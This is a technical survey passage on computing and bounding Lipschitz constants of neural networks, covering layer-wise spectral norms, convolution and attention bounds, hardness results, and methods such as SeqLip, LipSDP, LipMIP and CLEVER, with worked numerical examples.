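Underestimating a layer's constant is worse than overestimating it, because it can make the bound false. Luo and colleagues give constants of about 1.1 for Swish and 1.13 for GELU, two smooth alternatives to the ReLU whose slopes slightly exceed 1 for some positive inputs. Using 1 for GELU in a network with ten such layers would make the product too small by a factor of about 3.4.

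The softmax function turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Luo and colleagues correct its Lipschitz constant from 1 to 1/2, and *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that 1/2 is right for every ℓp norm. For example, two equal scores each get a weight of 0.5. Raising one score by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 changes the weights to about 0.55 and 0.45, so each weight moves about half as far as its score.

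Max pooling has constant 1 if its windows don't overlap. With 3 by 3 windows that move two pixels at a time, one pixel can be the largest in four windows. Changing it by 0.1 then changes four outputs by 0.1 each, a Euclidean distance of 0.2, so the constant is 2. The formula that Delattre and colleagues quote gives 4 because it uses the number of windows instead of its square root.

### Power iteration

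For a linear layer we need the spectral norm of the weight matrix W, which is its largest singular value. (The singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along a particular set of perpendicular directions.) Exact methods take time proportional to the cube of the matrix's width, so most researchers use power iteration:

1. Choose a random vector v of length 1.
2. Calculate Wv. Its length is the current estimate of the spectral norm.
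3. Multiply Wv by Wᵀ, rescale the result to length 1, and return to step 2 with this vector as the new v.

Each round enlarges the part of v that lies along the most-stretched direction more than the rest, so v gradually turns towards that direction. The earlier matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has spectral norm 6.7082. Starting from v = (1, 0), the first three estimates are 5, 6.6718 and 6.7077.

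The speed of convergence depends on the ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest. Luo and colleagues state that the error after T rounds is proportional to this ratio raised to the power T. In the example the ratio is 1/3, which would mean a threefold fall per round, but the error falls about 80-fold between the second and third estimates. It falls faster because each round multiplies by both W and Wᵀ, and a small error in the direction of v has only a second-order effect on the length of Wv. When the ratio is close to 1, v may take many rounds to settle.

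Each estimate is the factor by which the matrix stretches one particular vector, so it can't exceed the spectral norm, and stopping early gives an underestimate. Delattre and colleagues tested this on 100 random 2,000 by 1,000 matrices. The estimates were on average 3.3% too low after 10 rounds and 0.14% too low after 100.

If the estimate is 3.3% too low in each of 20 layers, the product is about half its correct value. The margin threshold √2·L·ε is also halved, so an image with a margin between the halved threshold and the correct one would count as certified without a guarantee that its label is stable. More rounds reduce the error but do not turn the estimate into an upper bound. If we start the example at (1, −1)/√2, exact arithmetic gives 2.236 in every round, because this vector is a singular vector for the second singular value. A random start makes such a failure unlikely but does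 not exclude it.

### Gram iteration

Delattre and colleagues propose Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It replaces W with WᵀW and repeats the operation on the result, squaring all the singular values at each step. At any stage, we can compute the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then take one square root per step to undo the squaring.

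The example matrix has squared singular values 45 and 5, so the first three estimates are

(45 + 5)^(1/2) = 7.0711, (45² + 5²)^(1/4) = 6.7288, (45⁴ + 5⁴)^(1/8) = 6.7083

Each sum consists of the largest singular value's term plus other nonnegative terms, so in exact arithmetic no estimate falls below the spectral norm. The largest term soon dominates the sum, so the estimates converge very fast. On the random matrices, 10 steps gave an error of 0.0007% in 1.8 milliseconds, while 100 rounds of power iteration took about 10 milliseconds and were less accurate.

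In Gram iteration, the matrix entries grow so quickly that the program has to rescale the matrix at every step. It must undo the rescaling at the end, or the result is no longer an upper bound. The method also needs the whole matrix in memory, whereas power iteration only needs a way to multiply vectors by W and Wᵀ.

### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer is linear, so its constant is also the spectral norm of its matrix, but that matrix is huge. With 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 by 32 image, it has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns, or about 4.3 billion entries.

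A common shortcut is to reshape the filters into a small matrix, with one row per output channel, and take its spectral norm. This gives the largest response to a single patch of the image, but patches overlap, so each input value affects several outputs. For example, a filter with weights (1, 1, 1) that moves along a row of pixels has a reshaped norm of √3 ≈ 1.73. But if the row wraps around at its ends and every pixel has the same value, every output is three times the input, so the layer's norm is 3. The reshaped norm is exact if the patches don't overlap, but otherwise it can be too small. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) calls it a useful heuristic for training but notes that it often differs considerably from the true norm.

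They calculate all the singular values exactly for convolutions with wraparound. A Fourier transform writes each channel of the image as a sum of waves, and the convolution mixes the channels without mixing waves of different frequencies. The huge matrix therefore splits into one small matrix per frequency. For the layer above, these are 1,024 matrices of 64 by 64, with about 4.2 million entries in total. The layer's spectral norm is the largest of their spectral norms. With the filter (1, 1, 1) there is only one channel, so each small matrix is a single number. That number is 3 for a constant signal and −1 for a signal that alternates between plus and minus, so the layer leaves the alternating signal's length unchanged.

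Delattre and colleagues apply Gram iteration to the small matrices. For the first layer of a trained ResNet-18, Gram iteration and the exact method both gave 15.91, but Gram iteration took 0.0024 seconds and the exact method took 18 seconds.

Another bound takes less computation and corrects the reshaped norm for the overlap. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) describes the method, which reshapes the filters in four ways, takes the smallest of the four norms and multiplies it by the square root of the filter's area. For 3 by 3 filters this factor is 3. With one channel and nine weights of 1, the bound is 3 × 3 = 9, which is exact on a wraparound image. With a single weight of 1 in the centre, the bound is 3, but the true norm is 1 because the layer returns its input unchanged. The paper tightens the bound by replacing the smallest reshaped norm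 with the norm of the filters as a four-dimensional array, which is never larger than any of the four reshaped norms.

Small errors in each layer's estimate matter because the product bound multiplies them. Delattre and colleagues compared methods on networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives each method's product bound as a multiple of the value from 100 rounds of power iteration per layer. The last column shows results for a fast formula that is accurate only when a filter has one input or one output channel.

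| Network | Gram iteration | Four reshapings | Fast formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1.14 | 23.9 | 4.9 billion |
| ResNet-18 | 1.47 | 87.9 | 30 billion |
| ResNet-152 | 1.92 | 83,900 | 2.9 × 10^96 |

These ratios compare product bounds with each other, so even a ratio of 1 would not show that the bound is close to the network's true constant. The version with four reshapings estimated the norms by power iteration, so its results were not certified upper bounds. For one layer of ResNet-18, it gave 2.03, below the reference value of 2.05.

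### Padding and stride

Most networks pad the edges of an image with zeros instead of wrapping it around, and this can make the norm larger. On a row of three pixels, the filter (1, −1), which subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from it, has norm 1.73 with wraparound and 1.80 with a zero after the last pixel.

The difference shrinks as the image grows, but it can still invalidate a bound. Delattre and colleagues write that their values for ResNet-18 are always above the zero-padded reference, but their table lists a layer at 4.39 with a reference of 4.41. Power iteration never overestimates, so the true norm of that layer must be at least 4.41, apart from rounding. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that methods exact for wraparound padding can have large errors with other common types of padding.

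One remedy is to add the zeros first and calculate the wraparound norm on the enlarged image. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) points out that neither adding zeros nor cropping the output can increase a vector's length, so a bound for the enlarged image also holds for the original layer. In the example, the enlarged row has four pixels and a wraparound norm of 2, which is above 1.80.

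*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) extends Gram iteration to zero padding. The method convolves the filters with themselves at each step, which avoids building the layer's huge matrix. The sums of the absolute weights in the resulting filters give an upper bound that converges to the layer's spectral norm.

A layer with a stride of 2 calculates only every second output in each direction. *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports no known practical algorithm for computing all the singular values of such layers and uses power iteration to compute the largest. Ignoring the stride still gives a certified bound, because leaving out outputs can't increase the norm, but the bound may be well above the true norm. For example, the filter (1, 1) has norm 2 with a stride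 of 1 but only 1.41 with a stride of 2.

### Batch normalisation

After training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another. The multiplier is a learned scale divided by the square root of the sum of the channel's variance and a small constant. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value of these multipliers. A channel with scale 1 and variance 0.01 has a multiplier of about 10. Delattre and colleagues note that calculations of a network's constant rarely include this factor, but without it the product of the layers' constants isn't a valid bound.

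It is best to combine batch normalisation with the linear layer before it and calculate a single spectral norm. Multiplying separate norms can overestimate the constant because the two steps may stretch different channels most, as in the earlier pair of layers with a product bound of 9 and a true constant of 0.3. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* calculates combined norms of this kind for convolutional layers.

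During training, batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so one example's output also depends on the other examples in the batch. The formula with fixed multipliers no longer applies.

### Self-attention

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, represent a text as a list of vectors called tokens. A self-attention layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get its query, key and value. It then replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens' values. To find the weights, it calculates the dot product of the token's query with every token's key, divides by a fixed number, and applies softmax.

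*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if the inputs are unbounded. This is because large tokens affect both the attention weights and the values being averaged. Suppose each token is a single number, the three learned matrices are all 1, and the tokens are 0, 10 and −10. The first token's query is 0, so it gives all three tokens a weight of 1/3 and its output is 0. If we change the first token to 0.01, the weights on 10 and −10 become 0.37 and 0.30, and its output rises to 0.67, which is 67 times the change in the input. If the other two tokens are 100 and −100, the slope at 0 is about 6,667.

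*A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) attributes Kim and colleagues' result to an unbounded variance. In the example, the variance of the three tokens under the first token's weights is 66.7, which is nearly the whole slope. Kim and colleagues propose a version of attention that replaces the dot product with the distance between tokens, and they prove that it has a finite Lipschitz constant. Distant tokens then receive almost no weight, so their size adds little to the slope.

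Ordinary attention does have a finite constant on a bounded set of inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction matters little in practice because the set of possible inputs is finite. But the size of the set determines the size of the bound. In a result that Luo and colleagues restate, Castin and colleagues (2024) show that for m tokens, each of length at most R, the constant is at most

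√3 · ‖W_V‖ · √(‖A‖² · R⁴ · (4m + 1) + m)

where A combines the query and key matrices with the fixed divisor, and the double bars around matrices stand for spectral norms. If ‖W_V‖ and ‖A‖ are both 1, the bound for 100 tokens is 39 at R = 1 and about 3,470 at R = 10. With 10,000 tokens and R = 10 it is about 34,600. For large R, the bound therefore grows as R² times the square root of the number of tokens.

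Yudin and colleagues (2025) use the actual attention weights at a given input x. Their bound, again as Luo and colleagues restate it, is

‖W_V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2 · ‖x‖² · ‖A‖ · M)

where P is the matrix of attention weights and M is the largest spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian for any token. M is at most 1/2, and it is close to 0 if every token gives nearly all its weight to a single token. The number of tokens enters through ‖x‖ and ‖P‖. For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the formula gives about 134, twice the actual value of 67. The bound of Castin and colleagues for three tokens of length at most 10 is 625, but it covers every such input. The formula of Yudin and colleagues describes the slope at one input, so a robustness guarantee would require its largest value over the whole ball of perturbations.

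Many transformers apply layer normalisation before attention. It subtracts the mean of each token's entries and divides by the square root of the sum of their variance and a small constant. Before any learned scale and shift, this limits the length of every token to the square root of its number of entries, which provides a value for R. But when a token's entries are almost equal, the division can amplify a small change, by a factor of up to 316 if the small constant is 10^(−5), a common choice.

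The product bound for a whole transformer is therefore very large. With 768 entries per token, R is √768 ≈ 27.7. For 1,000 tokens, with ‖W_V‖ and ‖A‖ still equal to 1, the bound of Castin and colleagues is about 84,000 per attention layer. Multiplying this over twelve attention layers gives about 10^59, without counting the other layers.

### Why the product is too large

The product bound can be twice the true constant even when every layer's constant is exact. The networks ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, and ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, both have a true constant of 1. In each network, the first layer maps x to (x, −x) and has spectral norm √2. The last layer adds or subtracts the two values and also has norm √2, so the product bound is 2.

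A stack of twenty copies of either network still computes |x| or x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product bound is 2^20 = 1,048,576.

The two networks have the same product bound for different reasons. Away from 0, each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it. Let gᵢ be 1 if unit i is active and 0 if it is not. The slope of the first network is g₁ − g₂, which is at most 1 in absolute value. Changing the input moves the first layer's output along (1, −1), but the last layer stretches vectors most along (1, 1), which is perpendicular to it. The product bound is too large for this network because it is calculated as if the two directions lined up.

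In the second network, the layers do line up. Its slope is g₁ + g₂, which would be 2 if both units were active, but they never are, because x and −x can't both be positive. To find the true constant, we therefore have to know which units can be active together, as well as how the layers align. Semidefinite and exact methods use more of this information but require much more computation.

Luo and colleagues recount a calculation by Virmaux and Scaman (2018) of how much misalignment could matter in wide networks. The calculation assumes that each layer's most-stretched direction is random and independent of the next layer's, and that each layer stretches all other directions very little. Even with the worst possible choice of active units, each connection between two layers then reduces the bound by a factor of about π. A ten-layer network has nine such connections, so its product bound would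 be too large by a factor of at least π⁹, or about 30,000. Training makes the directions of neighbouring layers depend on each other, so the factor for a trained network may be quite different.

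## Tighter estimates and what they cost

Several methods improve on the product bound by using information about how the layers align and which units can be active together. For small ReLU networks, the constant can even be computed exactly. These improvements take more computing time, and hardness results show that for some networks the extra time is unavoidable.

### What the hardness results cover

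In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) prove that computing the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. No known algorithm can therefore compute it in polynomial time for all such networks, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The hardness proof uses a network that adds up the outputs of its hidden units, f(x) = Σ ReLU(wⱼ · x). The gradient at x is the sum of the vectors wⱼ of the units that are active there. If these vectors are linearly independent, every combination of active units occurs at some input, so L is the length of the longest sum of any subset of the vectors. With w₁ = (3, 0) and w₂ = (−1, 2), the possible sums have lengths 3, 2.24 and 2.83, so L = 3, while the product bound is 4.61. With 100 units there are about 10^30 subsets, and finding the one with the longest sum is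 a known NP-hard problem.

This result applies to exact computation in the worst case, and it requires inputs with many dimensions. With two inputs, 100 hidden units divide the plane along 100 lines into at most 5,051 pieces. The gradient is constant on each piece, so a computer can check the gradient on every piece.

The Lipschitz constant is hard to approximate as well as NP-hard to compute exactly. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) prove this for networks with a single output and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that a standard logic problem takes exponential time. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of s^(1−c) of the true constant, for any c > 0. Here s is the size of the network's description, which grows at least in proportion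 to the number of inputs and units.

The theorem implies a weaker result for the Euclidean norm. The ℓ∞ constant lies between the Euclidean constant and √d times that constant, where d is the input dimension. An algorithm that always estimated the Euclidean constant to within a factor of k would therefore estimate the ℓ∞ constant to within a factor of k√d. Since d is at most s, k can't be much below √s.

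Jordan and Dimakis conclude that no polynomial-time method can have nontrivial provable guarantees. This is slightly too strong, because several fast methods give certified upper bounds, which can be close to the true constant for a particular network. The theorem only rules out a polynomial-time method whose estimate is guaranteed to be close for every network.

### SeqLip

Scaman and Virmaux's SeqLip method corrects the product bound for misaligned layers. It writes each weight matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the coordinate axes and another rotation, then splits each inner matrix's stretch evenly between the activation layers on either side. For each activation layer, SeqLip finds the pattern of active units that gives the largest spectral norm. It then multiplies these norms together across layers.

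The earlier networks ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x| and ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x both have a true Lipschitz constant of 1 and a product bound of 2. SeqLip tries all four patterns of active units and returns 1 for |x| and 2 for x. When twenty copies of each network are stacked, it returns 1 for the |x| stack and 1,048,576 for the x stack, so it removes all of the product bound's error for |x| but none for x.

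Trying every pattern takes 2^m steps for a layer of m units, which Scaman and Virmaux consider feasible up to about 20 units. For wider layers they search for a good pattern by gradient ascent, and they report an error of at most 1% where they could check it. For very large layers they also keep only the 200 largest singular values. Both shortcuts can make the estimate too low, so this greedy version does not give a certified upper bound. On AlexNet it reduced the estimate from 36.2 million to 5.45 million.

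### LipSDP

Fazlyab and colleagues (2019) introduced LipSDP, which handles all the layers together. It uses only one fact about each activation, that its slope lies between 0 and 1. If a unit's input changes by a and its output by p, then p lies between 0 and a, so p(a − p) is never negative.

Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, give the version for one hidden layer. Written out for a change Δx in the input and the resulting change Δf in the output, it looks for the smallest ρ for which some nonnegative multipliers tⱼ satisfy

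(Δf)² + 2 · Σ tⱼpⱼ(aⱼ − pⱼ) ≤ ρ · ‖Δx‖²

for all values of Δx and pⱼ. Since the sum is never negative for a real network, (Δf)² is at most ρ‖Δx‖², and √ρ is an upper bound on L. Finding the best ρ and multipliers is a semidefinite programme, because the inequality says that a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalue.

We can solve it by hand for the two small networks. The inputs to the units change by Δx and −Δx, and we call the changes in their outputs p and q. For |x|, Δf = p + q, and with both multipliers equal to 1 the left side becomes

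Δx² − (p − q − Δx)²

This is at most Δx², so ρ = 1 and LipSDP returns the exact constant, 1.

For x, Δf = p − q. With both multipliers equal to 2, the left side is

4Δx² − (p − q − 2Δx)² − 2(p + q)²

so ρ = 4 works and the bound is 2. No other multipliers do better. If p = Δx and q = −Δx, both slopes are 1, the terms with multipliers vanish and the left side is 4Δx². LipSDP therefore gives no improvement on the product bound here, because its conditions allow both units to be active at once.

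The programme can't exclude that case because it contains the weights but not the biases, the fixed numbers that each layer adds. The network ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x) has the same weights, and both of its units are active between −1 and 1, where its slope is 2. Any method that uses only the weights therefore has to return at least 2 for both networks.

With one hidden layer, SeqLip's exhaustive search gives a bound at least as tight as LipSDP's, because it finds the worst set of slopes exactly. But LipSDP avoids this exponential search, and in deeper networks it has the further advantage of not choosing each layer's slopes separately.

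#### An error in the original version

The original LipSDP also allowed multipliers that link pairs of units, intended to tighten the bound. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) notes that later work reported counterexamples to this full-matrix form, and that using one multiplier per unit avoids them.

The linked form assumes that the slope condition also holds for the difference between two units, but this can fail even in a small network. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. The inputs to both units increase by 1, so the difference between the inputs does not change. But the first unit's output increases by 1 and the second's stays the same, so the difference between the outputs increases by 1. With a linking multiplier of 1/2, the full-matrix programme accepts ρ =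 0, which wrongly implies that the function is constant. With one multiplier per unit, the programme returns the correct value of 1.

Anyone who uses existing LipSDP software should check which form it implements, because a bound from the linked form may be false.

#### Running time

The size of the matrix in LipSDP grows with the total number of units. According to ul Abdeen and colleagues, the semidefinite step in their related training method takes time proportional to the cube of this number, so doubling the units makes it eight times slower. A faster variant of LipSDP uses one multiplier per layer, which was enough for both small networks above.

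Another way to save time is to split a deep network into blocks, bound each block and multiply the results. This loses information where the blocks meet. A theorem of ul Abdeen and colleagues covers the extreme case of one condition per layer, in which the best value is the square of the layer's spectral norm. Multiplying these values gives the square of the product bound, so the resulting estimate is no tighter than the product bound.

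### LipMIP

LipMIP, a method by Jordan and Dimakis, computes the local constant exactly. It describes the network and how its gradient is calculated as a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 if its input is positive and 0 if it is negative. The solver searches a bounded region of inputs for the largest gradient.

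The gradient calculation multiplies numbers by these variables, which is not a linear operation. But if a number z is known to lie between −5 and 5, the product y = gz is fully described by four linear inequalities:

−5g ≤ y ≤ 5g and z − 5(1 − g) ≤ y ≤ z + 5(1 − g)

The inequalities force y to be 0 if g = 0 and to equal z if g = 1. LipLP, a faster version of LipMIP, lets g take any value between 0 and 1. If g = 0.5 and z = 4, the inequalities then allow any y from 1.5 to 2.5. Because of this slack, LipLP gives an upper bound instead of the exact constant. Stopping LipMIP's solver early also leaves a valid upper bound.

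Jordan and Dimakis describe LipMIP mainly for networks with one output and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, and extend it to several outputs and some other norms. LipMIP's running time is exponential in the worst case.

For the network that computes x, L can be calculated exactly from the slopes on each side of 0. One unit is active on each side and the slope is 1 on both, so L = 1. LipMIP would return 2, because at x = 0 the inputs to both units are 0 and its programme allows both variables to be 1. Jordan and Dimakis prove exactness only for networks in general position. With one input, this condition rules out two units switching at the same point. They also prove that almost all networks satisfy it.

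The exception has some practical relevance, because a tiny change in a bias, such as a rounding error, can double the true constant. Lowering the second unit's bias by 0.001 gives ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x − 0.001), whose constant is 1. Raising it by 0.001 instead makes the constant 2, because both units are then active between 0 and 0.001.

### Restricting the inputs

Many units cannot switch between active and inactive if the input stays in a small region. For the network that computes x, inputs between 4 and 6 keep the first unit active and the second inactive, so the slope is exactly 1. A method that uses this information does not have to allow for both units being active.

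Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, finds such units by bound propagation. It calculates a range for every unit's input, layer by layer, and from these ranges a range for every entry of the gradient. Take the network

f(x) = 2 · ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 0.2) − ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)

and let each coordinate vary by up to 0.1 around (0.5, 0.2). The first unit's input stays between 1.1 and 1.9, so the unit is always active. The second unit's input lies between −0.4 and 0.2, so it may be active or not. The gradient is (6 − g, −2 − 2g), where g is 0 or 1.

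Bounding each entry of the gradient separately gives absolute values of at most 6 and 4, so the ℓ∞ constant is at most 10, compared with 12 from the product bound. The true constant is 9. It is below 10 because the first entry is 6 only when g = 0 and the second is −4 only when g = 1. If the coordinates may vary by only 0.02, the second unit is always inactive, so the gradient is always (6, −2) and the constant is exactly 8.

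Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, combine this idea with LipSDP. Their method computes each unit's input at the centre of a Euclidean ball and a bound on the Lipschitz constant from the network's input to that unit. Within the ball, the unit's input differs from its value at the centre by at most this bound times the radius. This range gives narrower limits on the activation function's slope. For example, a ReLU whose input stays positive has a slope of exactly 1. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower limits never make the LipSDP bound larger.

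Smooth activations also benefit, even though they never switch off completely. If the input to a tanh stays between 1 and 2, its slope is between 0.07 and 0.42 instead of between 0 and 1. (The formula that Xu and Sivaranjani print for the upper limit on tanh slopes is wrong if the range contains 0. For inputs between −1 and 2 it also gives 0.42, but the slope at 0 is 1. Their general definition, the largest slope in the range, is correct.)

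The method is fast because LipSDP's matrix links only neighbouring layers. Xu and Sivaranjani replace the large matrix condition with an equivalent sequence of small ones and choose the multipliers one layer at a time, so the running time grows in proportion to depth. They offer three versions: Acc uses one multiplier per unit, Fast uses one per layer, and CF replaces the small optimisation problems with a formula.

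The tests used fully connected networks with random weights, five inputs and a ball of radius 1. The networks had 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 units, and the time limit was ten minutes. LipSDP's estimates were among the tightest, but its running time rose quickly with depth. Acc's estimates were about as tight. SeqLip did not finish on networks with five layers of 40 units.

On networks with 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 units, LipSDP could no longer process a whole network within the one-hour limit, so Xu and Sivaranjani split each network into blocks of ten layers. For one network with 40 layers of 100 units, the bound from Acc was more than 10 million times smaller than the bound from the split LipSDP. They attribute such large differences to networks that are nearly flat over the chosen ball. Because Acc's bound is local and LipSDP's is global, the comparison shows how much restricting the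 inputs can help, but not how loose LipSDP is as a global bound.

### Bounds that can use a local constant

A small local Lipschitz constant helps a generalisation bound only if the proof doesn't also require a constant over a larger region. The covering theorem can use local constants because its proof compares each training example only with points in the same cell. If a share qᵢ of the training examples lies in cell i, and cᵢ is the loss's constant on the ball around that cell, the width term 2cr becomes 2r · Σ qᵢcᵢ. If the constant is 1 in cells containing 95% of the examples and 20 in the others, the average is 1.95, while the original theorem would use 20. The theorem's conditions on the cells and its sampling term stay the same.

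Certified accuracy on a test set can use a different Lipschitz constant for each image, because each certificate depends only on that image and the trained network. The constant must hold in a ball around the image at least as large as the perturbation, so for an image with margin m and a constant L that holds within a distance R, the certified distance is the smaller of R and m/(√2·L). With m = 1.5, L = 1 and R = 0.5, m/(√2·L) is about 1.06, so the certified distance is 0.5. A larger ball raises R but usually also raises L, so trying several sizes can give a larger certified distance.

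Xu and Sivaranjani did this for a network with three hidden layers of 128 units, trained on MNIST with a penalty on its Jacobian. The average certified distance over 20 test images was 6.14 times the distance that the product bound of 236 gives.

The margin threshold √2·L·ε applies to new data only if L is a valid Lipschitz constant around every possible input. The region where L holds can be smaller than the whole space. For images, it can be the set of all valid pixel values, extended by ε.

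Bounds on the complexity of a whole class of networks cannot simply use a constant measured on one network. Replacing the product of spectral norms in Bartlett and colleagues' bound with a smaller number from LipSDP or LipMIP gives a formula that their theorem doesn't support. Wei and Ma needed their augmented loss to use slopes at the training examples.

### Lower bounds from gradients

Any two inputs give a lower bound on L, because L can't be smaller than the ratio of the output distance to the input distance. The size of the gradient at any input where the function has one is also a lower bound. The simplest method is to compute the gradient's size at many inputs and keep the largest value.

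Random inputs can miss a steep region. Suppose a function is flat between −1 and 1, except for a spike 0.002 wide where its slope is 100 in absolute value. Each random point has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the spike, so a sample of 1,000 points has a 37% chance of missing it, which would make the estimate of L 0 instead of 100.

Searching for the steepest point is better in principle, but a ReLU network's gradient is constant on each piece, so gradient ascent on the gradient's size has no direction to follow. Scaman and Virmaux instead used simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape local maxima. This is also unreliable, since on a ten-layer network with two inputs it found a slope of only 5.77, while the training data alone gave 10.04 and a grid search found 17.1.

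Automatic differentiation can also return a gradient that is too large at a point where a ReLU switches. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x. The software library PyTorch sets the slope of a ReLU at 0 to 0, so it returns a gradient of 2 at x = 0. Using this gradient as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant gives 2, although the true constant is 1. Moving such points slightly before computing the gradient avoids the problem.

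### CLEVER and gradient masking

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates the local Lipschitz constant while allowing for steeper points that sampling missed. It draws many batches of random inputs near an example and records the largest gradient norm in each batch. It then fits an extreme-value distribution, which describes the maxima of large samples, to these norms and uses the distribution's upper end point as the estimate. The estimate may be above or below the true constant, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

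Ian Goodfellow objected in 2018 that gradient masking can make CLEVER fail. A model masks its gradients if its slopes at most inputs are a poor guide to how the output changes over a short distance. Suppose a model first rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1. Its gradient is zero at almost every input, so the maximum in every batch is 0, and so is the estimated constant. Yet moving a pixel from 0.549 to 0.551 changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, which may change the label.

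Weng and colleagues replied with a version that replaces a rounding step with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradients. This works if the tester knows which step hides the slopes. It does not answer the more general objection that the method only estimates a bound and does not guarantee one, since a network without any rounding step can also have narrow steep regions that the estimate may miss.

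### A comparison with exact values

Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to measure the errors of the other methods. Networks in one set had three hidden layers of 20 units and distinguished the handwritten digits 1 and 7, with each pixel allowed to vary by up to 0.1. Networks in the other set had ten inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 units, and their inputs could range over the whole unit cube. The table gives each estimate as a multiple of the exact local constant, and the average time in seconds.

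| Method | Digits, estimate | Digits, time | Synthetic data, estimate | Synthetic data, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled gradients | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| CLEVER | 0.63 | 20.6 | 1.28 | 1.8 |
| LipMIP | 1.00 | 69.2 | 1.00 | 38.8 |
| LipLP | 1.39 | 0.23 | 4.62 | 0.03 |
| Fast-Lip | 1.63 | 0.002 | 4.88 | 0.001 |
| LipSDP | 2.14 | 20.6 | 1.39 | 2.7 |
| SeqLip | 2.20 | 0.02 | 1.99 | 0.02 |
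| Product bound | 3.13 | below 0.001 | 10.97 | below 0.001 |

The two fast local methods gave tighter bounds than LipSDP on the digits but much looser ones on the synthetic data, probably because of the size of the region. Many units keep the same state throughout a small region, but few do over the whole cube, so there the bound depends more on how well a method handles units whose state is uncertain. The comparison also puts LipSDP at a disadvantage, because LipSDP bounds the global Euclidean constant and the experiment measured a local constant in another norm.

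On the digits, CLEVER took about 60 times as long as plain sampling, and its estimate was only slightly closer to the true Lipschitz constant. An estimate that is 0.63 times the true constant makes the guaranteed distance look 1.59 times as large as it is. On the synthetic data, CLEVER's estimate was too high instead.

LipMIP took an average of 69 seconds on the digits, with a standard deviation of 70 seconds. These networks have only 60 hidden units, and Jordan and Dimakis don't expect the method to scale to large image classifiers. They also found that the absolute errors of the other methods grew during training. Results on random networks, such as Xu and Sivaranjani's, may therefore make these methods look more accurate than they are on trained networks.

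### How wide the interval is

A single estimate of L is hard to interpret, so it is best to report a lower and an upper value together. Both should use the same norm and region, and the report should state whether the upper value is certified. A large gap between the two values shows that L is poorly known.

Scaman and Virmaux give both values for networks of different depths. The fully connected networks have 20 units per layer and only two inputs, so a grid search comes close to the true constant. For the convolutional networks, trained on MNIST, they find the lower value by simulated annealing and use the greedy version of SeqLip.

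| Network | Layers | Gradients at the data | Best lower value | SeqLip | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 4 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 21 | 33 |
| Fully connected | 5 | 6.8 | 7.1 | 73 | 134 |
| Fully connected | 7 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 130 | 295 |
| Fully connected | 10 | 10 | 17 | 2,463 | 19,248 |
| Convolutional | 4 | 13 | 26 | 86 | 174 |
| Convolutional | 5 | 17 | 22 | 335 | 790 |
| Convolutional | 7 | 31 | 44 | 3,629 | 12,141 |
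| Convolutional | 10 | 38 | 108 | 820,000 | 4.5 million |

For the fully connected networks, almost all of the gap between the lower and upper values comes from the upper value being too high. At ten layers, the largest gradient at the data is 59% of the grid-search value, while SeqLip is 144 times the grid-search value and the product bound is about 1,100 times it. For the convolutional networks, nobody knows where in the gap the true constant lies. At ten layers, the product bound is about 42,000 times the best lower value, which Scaman and Virmaux suspect is too low.

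A rough calculation for random weights shows why the interval grows so quickly with depth. Suppose the network has m inputs and m ReLUs in every hidden layer, and its weights are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. At a typical input about half the units in each layer are active, so each layer multiplies the length of the gradient by about √(m/2). The spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix is about 2√m. The product bound therefore exceeds the gradient at a typical input by a factor of about 2.83 per hidden layer, or about 11,600 for nine hidden layers, whatever their width. The true constant lies between the two, and may be well above the typical gradient because the network may be much steeper at some inputs than at a typical one.

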